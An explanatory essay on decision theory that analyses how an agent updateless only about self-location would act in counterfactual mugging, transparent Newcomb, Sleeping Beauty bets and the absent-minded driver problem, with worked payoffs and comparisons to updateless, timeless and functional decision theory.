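# Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb for agents that are updateless only about self-location

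## The two problems and the agent they test

Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. In each, a predictor foresees what the agent would do and hands out money based on that prediction. Before choosing, the agent learns a fact about the world (how a coin landed, or what a box contains). Given that fact, one option looks clearly better, but an agent that could have planned its response in advance would have planned to take the other.

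Writers on the subject have mostly used the two problems to compare agents that act on everything they have learned with agents that follow the best plan made in advance. A third kind of agent, between these two, ignores information about where or when it is, or which of several copies of itself is deciding, but still takes account of what it observes about the world at large. Its behaviour depends on details that the usual statements of the problems leave open.

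### Prior, policy and ex ante value

Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws a ball, shows it to the agent, sets it aside, and offers $9 for a correct guess at the colour of the next ball. Before the first draw, the agent thinks the second ball is equally likely to be red or white. These starting probabilities are part of its *prior*. If the first ball is red, four red balls and five white ones remain, so the probability that the second is red falls to 4/9. *Conditioning* means revising probabilities in this way, by discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the rest.

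A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, such as "name the colour you were not shown". The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected payoff computed from the prior, before any observation. Here, naming the colour not shown wins $9 with probability 5/9, so its ex ante value is $5. The ex ante value is $4.50 for always naming red and $4 for repeating the colour shown.

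The agent could pick the best policy in advance, or it could condition on the first ball and then pick the best guess. Either way, it guesses the colour it was not shown. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) uses a longer version of this urn to illustrate that an agent can reproduce ordinary learning without ever explicitly conditioning. The two methods agree because the agent's winnings after a red ball depend only on what it guesses after a red ball. A predictor can break that condition by making the payoff in one case depend on what the agent would do in another.

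### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this literature first appeared. Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

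Once the coin has landed against the agent, paying will gain it nothing. For someone who does not yet know how the coin landed, though, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract binding itself to pay. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no use for a reputation for paying. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches of reality, so another version of the agent might really collect the $10,000. Nesov therefore stipulates in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all branches. The heads case then happens in practically no branch, so paying the $100 earns nobody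 the $10,000.

A commenter under Nesov's post traced an earlier version of the idea to Joshua Von Korff, whose work the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. Another commenter invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If an agent might meet either being, the better policy depends on the odds. With Nesov's dollar amounts, paying Omega has the higher ex ante value only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about one third. The example illustrates that an ex ante value is always relative to a prior, which has to be specified.

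### Transparent Newcomb

The second problem modifies Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. People who judge an act only by what it causes (causal evaluation) take both boxes, because their choice can no longer change the contents. People who judge an act by what it indicates (evidential evaluation) take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

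In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the million and the thousand before deciding whether to leave the thousand behind. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the variant to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose subject takes the contents of the opaque box and finds out what they are before deciding about the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the version with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's work of 2006. Seeing the million removes the evidential reason to leave the thousand, so on the standard account causal and evidential reasoners alike take both boxes.

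Versions of the problem differ over which response the predictor checks. In one version, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will take one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains why this can fail. Suppose an agent takes one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor predicts that the agent will take one box, it fills the box and the agent takes both; if it predicts that the agent will take both, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. Either prediction is false, so no accurate predictor of this agent can exist. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by barring agents from following such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor predicts. In their version, as in that of Yudkowsky and Soares, it fills the box if and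 only if it predicts that the agent would take one box *upon seeing the million*. Every policy settles what the agent would do in that case, and an agent that finds the box empty can take the $1,000 without making the prediction false.

Few people expect to meet such a predictor, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as a more familiar story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but is very good at detecting lies, and so rescues only people who will pay. Many readers who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes, which suggests that intuition alone is a poor guide.

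The two problems also differ in what the agent ends up with. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box and leaves the thousand behind still gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays Omega is $100 poorer, so any justification for paying has to come from a case that did not arise.

### Which world, and which awakening

How a coin landed is a *world fact*, meaning that it distinguishes one possible world (a complete way things might be) from another. *Self-locating information* is information about who, where or when one is within a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares the difference to that between drawing a map and placing the "you are here" arrow on it. One of its examples, from the philosopher David Lewis, is a pair of gods who each know every fact about the world they inhabit. They know that one of them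 lives on the tallest mountain and throws manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

The Sleeping Beauty problem is the best-known case that combines the two kinds of uncertainty. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought it to wide attention among philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and between the two they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. She knows the procedure beforehand, and every awakening feels the same to her.

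When Beauty wakes, she can ask how the coin landed, which is a question about which world is actual. She can also ask whether it is Monday or Tuesday, which is a question about where she is in that world, since, as Elga stresses, the two tails awakenings belong to the same possible world. The answer to one question can still help her answer the other. If someone tells her that it is Tuesday, she also learns that the coin landed tails, because she has no Tuesday awakening if it landed heads.

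After a quarter of a century of papers, there is still no agreement on what probability she should give to heads when she first wakes. One answer is 1/2, since she already knew that she would wake and has learned nothing that rules out either world. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) is a recent defence of 1/2. Elga argued for 1/3, which is also the share of awakenings that would follow heads over many repetitions. An agent that has to act must also decide whether it is choosing for this awakening alone or for every awakening that it cannot tell apart from this one.

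### Three ways to use what one learns

A *fully updating agent* conditions on everything it learns, including evidence about its own location, and then takes the act with the highest expected value. A *fully updateless agent* chooses the policy with the highest ex ante value under a fixed prior, without conditioning on its observations, and then does whatever that policy assigns to its present observation. MacDermott and colleagues add that thinking in terms of policies does not by itself make an agent updateless. An agent that conditions on what it has seen before looking for the best policy will normally act as a fully updating agent does.

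Updateless decision theory goes back to a post by Wei Dai, though the post does not yet use the name. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to August 2009, five months after Nesov's. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives some input, its memories and sensations, and must return an output. The world is also a program, but the agent may not know which one. The agent looks through all the candidate worlds for places where its own code runs on this input, or where something else depends on the result. It then returns the output with the best consequences across all the candidate worlds, weighted by the prior. Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped.

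This procedure ignores both the agent's location within a world and which world is actual. *another attempt to explain udt* (2010) shows how readily ignoring the first leads to ignoring the second. The post starts from Sleeping Beauty, who can act as if it were both days until she learns which day it is, because "You're all your copies at once." It then treats Omega's coin the same way, with the agent choosing for the heads universe and the tails universe together. But someone could accept this reasoning about location within a world and reject it about which world is actual.

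The *hybrid agent* does this by ruling out the worlds in which nobody has its observation, giving no extra weight to worlds that contain more copies of it, and choosing for all its copies. A copy is an instance of the agent that has the same observation and so makes the same choice. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, describes the belief half of this design as self-sampling with a minimal reference class, or the minimal-reference-class rule for short. A close relative appears in game theory, where *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs evidential decision theory with a rule it calls "generalized double halving".

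The usual reason to want such an agent is a set of bets on Sleeping Beauty's coin, which DiGiovanni adapts from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. With convenient numbers, suppose that on Sunday Beauty can accept a bet that wins her $17 on heads and loses her $14 on tails. At each awakening she can accept another, which loses her $19 on heads and wins her $6 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin falls (17 − 19 on heads, and −14 + 6 + 6 on tails). Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

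The Sunday bet is favourable to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. Suppose Beauty wakes, gives heads a probability of 1/3, and reasons evidentially, so she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at both tails awakenings. She values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, and takes it. She has counted the extra awakening twice in favour of tails, once by raising the probability of tails and once by doubling the winnings. The hybrid agent doubles the winnings but leaves heads at 1/2, so it values the bet at 1/2 × (−$19) + 1/2 × $12, or −$3.50, and declines.

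It is unclear how much this argument proves. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a variant that guarantees a loss for evidential reasoners whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. The variant works only if an agent's choice is also evidence about what it would do with different but symmetric information, so a defender of the hybrid can try to reject that assumption. DiGiovanni doubts that the original bets show any fault. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and if she cannot, she has no reason to think on waking as though it were still Sunday.

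The hybrid is also appealing because it still learns about the world in the ordinary way. Once the coin has landed tails, it seems strange to spend real money to benefit a heads world that, in DiGiovanni's words, "simply doesn't exist". However, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they criticize causal decision theory because its followers would rewrite themselves to follow something else. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its decision procedure when offered the chance to replace it.

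The first question about the hybrid agent is whether ignoring only its own location is enough to make it pay Omega and leave the thousand dollars in the box. The second is whether it would keep this design if it could rewrite itself.

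## How to specify the agent exactly

Whether the hybrid agent pays Omega depends on which possibilities it discards and whose choices it treats as its own. A four-step procedure specifies both. Suppose the agent has just made an observation, *o*.

1. List the possible worlds and give each its prior probability. A world here includes everything except the agent's own choices and what follows from them.
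2. Cross out every world in which nobody observes *o*. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, without giving a world extra weight for containing several copies.
3. For each available action, suppose that every copy observing *o* takes it, and work out the total payoff to all the copies in each remaining world.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

In symbols, let P(*w*) be the prior probability of world *w*, let P(*o*) be the combined prior probability of the worlds that contain *o*, and let U(*w*, *a*) be the total payoff in *w* if every copy observing *o* does *a*. The hybrid picks the action *a* that maximizes

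Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *a*) / P(*o*), summed over the worlds that contain *o*.

The fully updateless agent picks the policy *π* that maximizes

Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *π*), summed over all worlds,

and then does whatever *π* assigns to *o*. The division by P(*o*) has no effect on the choice, because it shrinks or stretches every action's score by the same factor. That leaves two real differences. The hybrid ignores the worlds without *o*, and it chooses a single action while taking its responses to other observations as given. The fully updateless agent keeps all the worlds and chooses all its responses together.

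*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) contains a simple test case for this. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two worlds each have probability 1/2, and she wakes in both, so step 2 removes neither. If she buys at price *x*, she loses *x* on heads, where she wakes once, and gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails, where she wakes twice. The expected total is 1 − 3*x*/2, which is positive for any price below £2/3. The hybrid therefore bets as though tails had probability 2/3, while believing it has probability 1/2. If someone tells her that it is Tuesday, step 2 removes the heads world and she will pay anything up to £1.

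### Rules for weighting worlds

Step 2 is the minimal-reference-class rule. The alternatives to it come from work on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an observer may infer from its own existence and situation. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* presents the main options as different ways to reweight a world after an observation.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, the agent multiplies a world's prior by the number of observers in it who have the observation. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, the agent multiplies the prior by the proportion of observers who have it within a chosen group called the reference class. If the reference class contains only observers with this observation, the proportion is 1 in every world that has any such observers, which gives step 2.

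The three rules give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the middle row of this table, the reference class is all of Beauty's awakenings during the experiment.

| Rule | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling, all awakenings | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling, minimal reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

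The middle row is awkward for anyone who wants to answer 1/2. Conitzer notes that Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book that works against people who change their answer on learning that it is Monday, whether they reason causally or evidentially. Double halfers, who answer 1/2 both times, escape it.

The Halfer Rule, a principle from philosophy, does the same thing as step 2. An agent following it updates its probabilities for worlds using only what its evidence implies about the world, then divides each world's probability among the places the agent might occupy in that world. The rule is controversial, and Conitzer (2015) argues against it in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*.

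Game theorists studying forgetful players arrived at the same rule. They group the decision points that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*. If a player knows only that she is somewhere in a certain information set, generalized double halving tells her to take each complete course of play that passes through the set at least once and divide its probability by the probability of reaching the set at all. A course that passes through the set twice gets no extra weight. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this rule in 1997 under the name "z-consistency".

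The other half of the hybrid is evidential choice, which means that if the player changes her action at one point in the information set, she assumes that she changes it at every point in the set. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that an agent with several instances in one environment is in the same position as a player who forgets. No copy knows what another has just learned. Results about forgetful players therefore carry over to agents with copies.

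### Counting each copy once

Step 2 gives no extra weight to copies because step 3 already includes them. Two sets of bets show what goes wrong when an agent counts copies twice or not at all.

In its original amounts, Briggs's Dutch book combines an even-money Sunday bet of $15 on heads with a bet at each waking that loses Beauty $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had earlier proposed a set with the sides reversed. The Sunday bet is $15 on tails, and each waking bet wins her $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. Accepting them all again loses her $5 either way.

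All four kinds of agent in the next table think the Sunday bets are fair, and will take them if the bookmaker adds a few cents. The table gives the value each agent puts on accepting a waking bet.

| Agent | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, weights worlds by copies | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Evidential, weights worlds by copies | −$10.00 | $0 |
| Causal, does not weight by copies | $0 | −$7.50 |
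| Evidential, does not weight by copies (the hybrid) | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |

An agent will also accept a bet it values at zero once the bookmaker adds a few cents, so each agent in the two middle rows accepts one of the Dutch books. The evidential agent that weights worlds by their number of copies counts the second tails awakening twice, and the causal agent that does not weight by copies never counts it.

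The other two agents decline both waking bets. The causal agent that weights by copies multiplies the probability of tails by the number of awakenings, while the hybrid multiplies the payoff. The two calculations are equivalent except for scale, with the hybrid's figures exactly one and a half times the causal agent's. According to Conitzer, Briggs proved that both combinations are safe from Dutch books in a class of similar problems, though the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

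Bets of this kind therefore cannot show which of the two combinations is right. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* responds to Hitchcock's challenge to the answer 1/2 by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. A defender of 1/3 can keep causal decision theory and do equally well. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer considers games in which the total payout is the sum of the agent's winnings at each awakening. In all of these games, a causal reasoner who answers 1/3 gets the highest expected payout as judged from the start.

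### The absent-minded driver

Only a problem whose payoffs do not simply add up across copies can separate the two surviving agents. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. A driver comes to two intersections that look identical, and at the second cannot remember having passed the first. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

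A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. The driver can do better by randomizing. A driver who continues with probability *p* at each intersection takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*². The expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A driver following this plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so it seems reasonable for a driver at an intersection to give probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose the driver now chooses *p* to maximize the expected payoff from here on. That payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*² at the first intersection and 4 − 3*p* at the second. Their average, weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, is highest at *p* = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan, even though reaching an intersection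 was certain all along. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, recount this as Piccione and Rubinstein's central puzzle, that the best plan is not consistent over time although no new information arrives.

The hybrid keeps to the plan. Nothing outside the driver's control is uncertain, so there is only one world, and it contains the observation. For each *p*, the hybrid supposes that it continues with probability *p* at both intersections and scores the whole trip. This again gives an expected payoff of 4*p* − 3*p*², so it chooses *p* = 2/3. It can still hold beliefs about which intersection it has reached. A trip through both intersections splits its probability between them, but the hybrid weights the whole trip's payoff by each share of that probability, so the expected payoff is still 4*p* − 3*p*².

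An evidential driver that weighted trips by the number of intersections they include would do slightly worse. It would maximize (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), continue with probability about 0.53, and average about 1.28 instead of 1.33.

The full version of *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares scoring a choice by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game with scoring it by its effect from the present situation onwards. It favours the first method for AI agents and teams, partly because the second requires the player to have beliefs about being at points that its own strategy never reaches. The hybrid has a similar problem, since step 2 gives no answer when P(*o*) is zero. This can happen when the agent's own policy ensures that it never observes *o*.

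### When the hybrid can follow the best plan

The driver case is an instance of a general theorem. If four conditions hold, the hybrid can follow any policy with the highest ex ante value.

- Whether a world contains the observation does not depend on how the agent would respond to it.
- In worlds without the observation, payoffs do not depend on that response either.
- Everyone with the observation acts alike, and their action is no evidence about what the agent does after any other observation.
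- The agent cares equally about the payoffs of all its copies.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy has the highest ex ante value, but the hybrid, having observed *o*, would rather do something else. Switching would raise the expected payoff across the worlds that contain *o* and, by the first two conditions, leave all other worlds unchanged. The new policy would therefore have a higher ex ante value than the old one, which contradicts the assumption.

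Oesterheld and Conitzer established the theorem for forgetful players, following related work by Piccione and Rubinstein, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* includes a proof. In the game trees used there, the first two conditions hold automatically, because a player can act at an information set only after reaching it, and a course of play that never reaches it contains no action there. A predictor fits into such a tree if it forecasts by simulating the agent on the same observation, since the simulated agent then belongs to the same information set. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore how far a similar idea works for causal reasoners.

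The converse of the theorem is false. The hybrid can also settle on a suboptimal policy, because it improves its response to one observation at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example. A player chooses left, centre or right. Going left brings her to a second choice that she cannot tell from the first. If she goes right at either point, she then chooses between X and Y without remembering how she got there. She earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She earns 1 for going right immediately and then choosing Y. Every other route earns nothing.

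Her best first move is to go right if she expects to choose Y later, and her best later choice is Y if she expects to go right immediately. She can't improve on this policy by changing only one response, so a hybrid with this policy will keep it and earn 1. A better policy is to toss a coin between left and right each time and then choose X. This produces left followed by right a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 5/4, but she would have to change both responses at once to adopt it.

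Wei Dai ranks decision procedures by which copies they can coordinate. The causal agent that weights worlds by copies ranks lowest because it cannot reliably coordinate even copies with the same observation. In Dai's example, an absent-minded driver gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second, and 2 for driving past both, so always continuing is best. But a causal driver who expects to exit at both intersections reasons that continuing just this once would lead to the second exit and a payoff of 0, and so exits. The hybrid ranks higher because it changes its action at both intersections together, and so continues.

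Updateless decision theory ranks highest because it can also coordinate copies that have different observations. Dai thought the original version, which selects an output for one input at a time, could probably handle some of these cases, but that others would need a version that selects the whole policy at once. The fully updateless agent, as defined here, selects the whole policy at once.

The hybrid's weaker guarantee can take much less computation to achieve. Tewolde and colleagues report that deciding whether a single forgetful player can reach a given expected payoff is NP-complete, even approximately, so nobody expects a fast general method. Finding a policy that the hybrid would have little reason to change takes polynomial time if the number of actions at each information set is fixed and only modest precision is needed.

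### Armstrong's theory and the meaning of total payoff

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory looks very much like the hybrid. An agent following it uses the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, without adjusting for how many observers they contain, and takes into account that its copies will decide as it does. If it adds up the gains of all its copies, it will pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, as the hybrid will.

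That price depends on what the agent values. Armstrong shows that a Beauty who cares about the average gain of her copies, instead of the total, will pay only £1/2, because two copies gaining £1 each are then no better than one. A selfish agent will pay £2/3 if she identifies with a particular body, and £1/2 if she identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists. So "total" in steps 3 and 4 is an assumption about the agent's aims, and someone who rejects it could accept the rest of the procedure and still bet differently.

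Armstrong describes the theory as "nothing but the Anthropic version" of updateless decision theory and the related functional decision theory, not as a compromise between updating and updatelessness. His main argument for the £2/3 price is that Beauty on Sunday would want her later selves to pay it, and would bind them to it if she could. That argument gives an agent no reason to discard worlds that its later observations rule out. The Sleeping Beauty examples can't distinguish the hybrid from updateless decision theory, because Beauty wakes in both worlds and the hybrid has neither to discard. Accepting Armstrong's prices therefore doesn't commit someone to step 2.

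Armstrong's theory also counts more agents as partners in a decision, including some that are not identical. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5 pence because she finds it attractive. The two are no longer identical, but each can still rely on the other to buy at any price below £2/3 and to refuse at any price more than 5 pence above that. Armstrong calls this a self-confirming linking, meaning that if both agents believe their choices match at those prices, the choices do match.

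### When copies and choices come apart

The hybrid assumes that having the same observation and making the same choice go together. DiGiovanni argues that a realistic agent could find either without the other, or could fail to care about its copies, and that in each case leaving the priors unchanged no longer guarantees good results by ex ante standards.

In Conitzer's Dutch book, Beauty makes matching choices after different observations. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's. On Sunday she can accept a bet that wins her 22 if the Tuesday room is grey and loses her 20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can accept a bet that loses her 24 if the Tuesday room is grey and wins her 9 otherwise. If she takes every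 bet, she loses 2 in all four worlds (22 − 24 if Tuesday is grey, and −20 + 9 + 9 if it is not).

Suppose she wakes in a white room. That rules out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, and leaves three equally likely worlds, two of which also contain a black room. If she assumes that her choice affects only what she does in white rooms, she values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, or −2, and declines. But white and black play the same role, so she has no apparent reason to decide differently in a black room. If she assumes that she will make the same choice in both, she counts two wins in each of the two favourable worlds, values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, and accepts.

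She has ruled out the only world in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money, so she overestimates the value of accepting it there. The hybrid avoids the loss if it regards only instances with the same observation as copies, but then it has to believe that its choice in a white room is no evidence about its choice in a black one. That is hard to believe for an agent that knows it runs the same procedure in both.

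In DiGiovanni's other example, people can observe the same thing without making the same choice. Ten people stand in cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays, say, $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A hybrid that chooses for everyone in a red jacket, and cares about them all, values the deal at 1/2 × $6 − 1/2 × $10, or −$2, and declines. But people who reason alike could still decide differently because of unconscious differences. In the extreme case, where the others' choices are independent of the agent's, an agent that keeps its probability of heads at 1/2 values the deal at 1/2 × $6 − 1/2 × $1, or $2.50, and accepts.

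Accepting is a mistake ex ante. Before the jackets are handed out, each person has a one in ten chance of getting a red jacket if the coin lands heads, so a policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × $6 − 1/2 × $1, or −$0.20 per person. The same mistake occurs if the choices match perfectly but each person cares only about their own money. In both cases, weighting the tails world by its ten red jackets would lower the probability of heads to 1/11 and make the deal worth about −$0.36, so each person would correctly refuse.

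## What the agent does in counterfactual mugging

Omega's game involves two possible worlds, one for each way the coin could land. Suppose for now that Omega predicts what the agent would do without running a copy of it, since running a copy could give the agent a reason to pay. The four steps are then as follows.

1. The heads world and the tails world each have a prior probability of 1/2.
2. The agent hears Omega report tails and ask for $100. Nobody hears this in the heads world, so the hybrid crosses that world out, and the probability of tails rises to 1.
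3. The tails world contains one copy of the agent. Its total payoff is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses.
4. The hybrid refuses.

The fully updateless agent assigns the same payoffs in the tails world but also includes the heads world in its expected value calculation. The $10,000 it would earn there raises the ex ante value of the policy of paying to $4,950, so the agent pays.

The hybrid's differences from a fully updating agent do not affect its choice here. The heads world also has probability zero under both the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, because nobody in it has heard Omega's request. Paying is worth −$100 under both causal and evidential evaluation. If the tails world contained several copies, each facing its own request, the hybrid would add up their losses and have even more reason to refuse.

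Dai's procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* also lets an agent ignore some worlds, though without setting their probabilities to zero. The agent may ignore a world if it never receives its present input there and nothing else there depends on its output. The heads world meets the first condition, because the agent never hears the request there, but not the second, because Omega's payment depends on how the agent would have answered. The hybrid's step 2 omits the second condition. The theorem that lets the hybrid follow the best plan does not apply here either, because it assumes that payoffs in worlds without the observation do not depend on the agent's response to it.

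### How large the prize would have to be

Let *p* be the probability of heads, *B* the prize and *C* the amount Omega asks for. The fully updateless agent pays when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With Nesov's amounts, a fully updateless agent pays as long as the chance of heads was above 1 in 101. The hybrid compares −*C*, its payoff from paying, with 0, its payoff from refusing. That comparison doesn't include the prize *B* or the prior chance of heads *p*, so the hybrid refuses to pay even one cent, however large they are.

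Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose Omega is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers. On heads, a payer gets the prize with probability *q*, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Paying is the better policy when *p*(2*q* − 1)*B* > (1 − *p*)*C*. For a fair coin and Nesov's amounts, this means Omega has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. The hybrid would refuse to pay even if Omega were perfect.

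The formula also implies that a large enough prize in the heads world justifies any cost in the tails world, and some people will count this in the hybrid's favour. Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an Omega that would have revealed an immensely valuable discovery on heads, but on tails asks the agent to murder fifteen people. One replied that they would do it, assuming Omega was trustworthy. Another objected that anyone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane. That is a reason to doubt the story, but it does not settle what to do if the story is true. The hybrid would not commit the murders, because it knows that nobody will receive the discovery.

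It is hard to find an everyday example that matches counterfactual mugging exactly. Another commenter described a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. People who replied tended to think that you owe him the money. But you will go on living next to Bob, and he might have given you the winnings even if he expected you not to repay him for a losing ticket. If there were no friendship and the winnings depended on your willingness to repay, the hybrid would not repay Bob.

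Refusing is the better policy ex ante if the agent is likely enough to meet No-mega, who rewards refusers, instead of Omega. The hybrid does well in that case only by luck, because it would refuse Omega however unlikely it was to meet No-mega.

### Why ignoring location does not help

When Sleeping Beauty buys a coupon on tails, her purchase at the other awakening takes place in the same world, so an agent that chooses for both awakenings can count both gains. Omega's $10,000 is in the heads world, which the agent has ruled out, rather than at another time or place in the tails world.

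The agent does pay in a version without a coin. Suppose Omega duplicates the agent and puts the duplicates in separate rooms. Omega tells one that it is in the paying room and asks it for $100, and gives the other $10,000 if it predicted that the first would pay. Each duplicate values the other's money as its own. Both payments happen in the only possible world, and a duplicate can't rule out that world by learning which room it is in. The duplicate in the paying room therefore counts a total gain of $9,900 and pays.

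Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, has the same difficulty as the hybrid. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes it as choosing as though you controlled the output of your computation everywhere that computation runs. One of its examples is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you can conclude that the Venusian display shows the same number, although no signal has travelled between them. A good prediction of an agent is linked to the agent's choice in much the same way, so a timeless agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

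The theory scores each action by its consequences given the rest of the universe, including the coin. By paying, the agent can make it the case that Omega expected payment, but on tails Omega does nothing with that expectation. Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post about cases the theory could not yet handle. In that post's version, Omega asks for $1,000 and the prize would have been $1,000,000, so refusing gives up $499,500 in expected value, as calculated before the coin flip. Yudkowsky thought the agent should pay, but he had no general theory that gave this answer, because the agent already knows it will not get the million by the time Omega asks. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, published a month later, acknowledges that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of the theory's open problems with an updateless approach.

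Some people doubted that the theory has to refuse. In a 2010 discussion thread, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one participant reported Nesov's view that someone could set the theory up by hand to pay, and added that others were sceptical. The obvious way is to have the agent not condition on the coin, but that would give up the feature that distinguishes the theory from an updateless one. Another participant argued that a theory called timeless ought to pay, because paying is worth $4,950 to the agent before the toss, while refusing is worth nothing before or after. This argument assumes that the earlier valuation should govern the later choice, which someone who refuses will deny.

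MacDermott and colleagues' classification separates what an agent thinks its choice can influence from whether it conditions on its observations. In one theory they describe, "updateful FDT", an agent's choice determines the choices of others running the same code, but the agent still conditions on what it sees. This theory closely resembles the hybrid, and as far as they knew, nobody had proposed it before. An agent following it would also refuse to pay Omega, because it too would have ruled out the world where it gets the prize.

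### A version that costs the refuser money either way

In Nesov's problem, an agent that refuses after tails ends up $100 richer than one that pays. The *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma* removes that advantage. Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, invented it independently, according to *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (Leong, 2026). Omega tosses a coin, reports the result, and asks the agent for $100 whether it landed heads or tails. Omega also pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on the opposite result.

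| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

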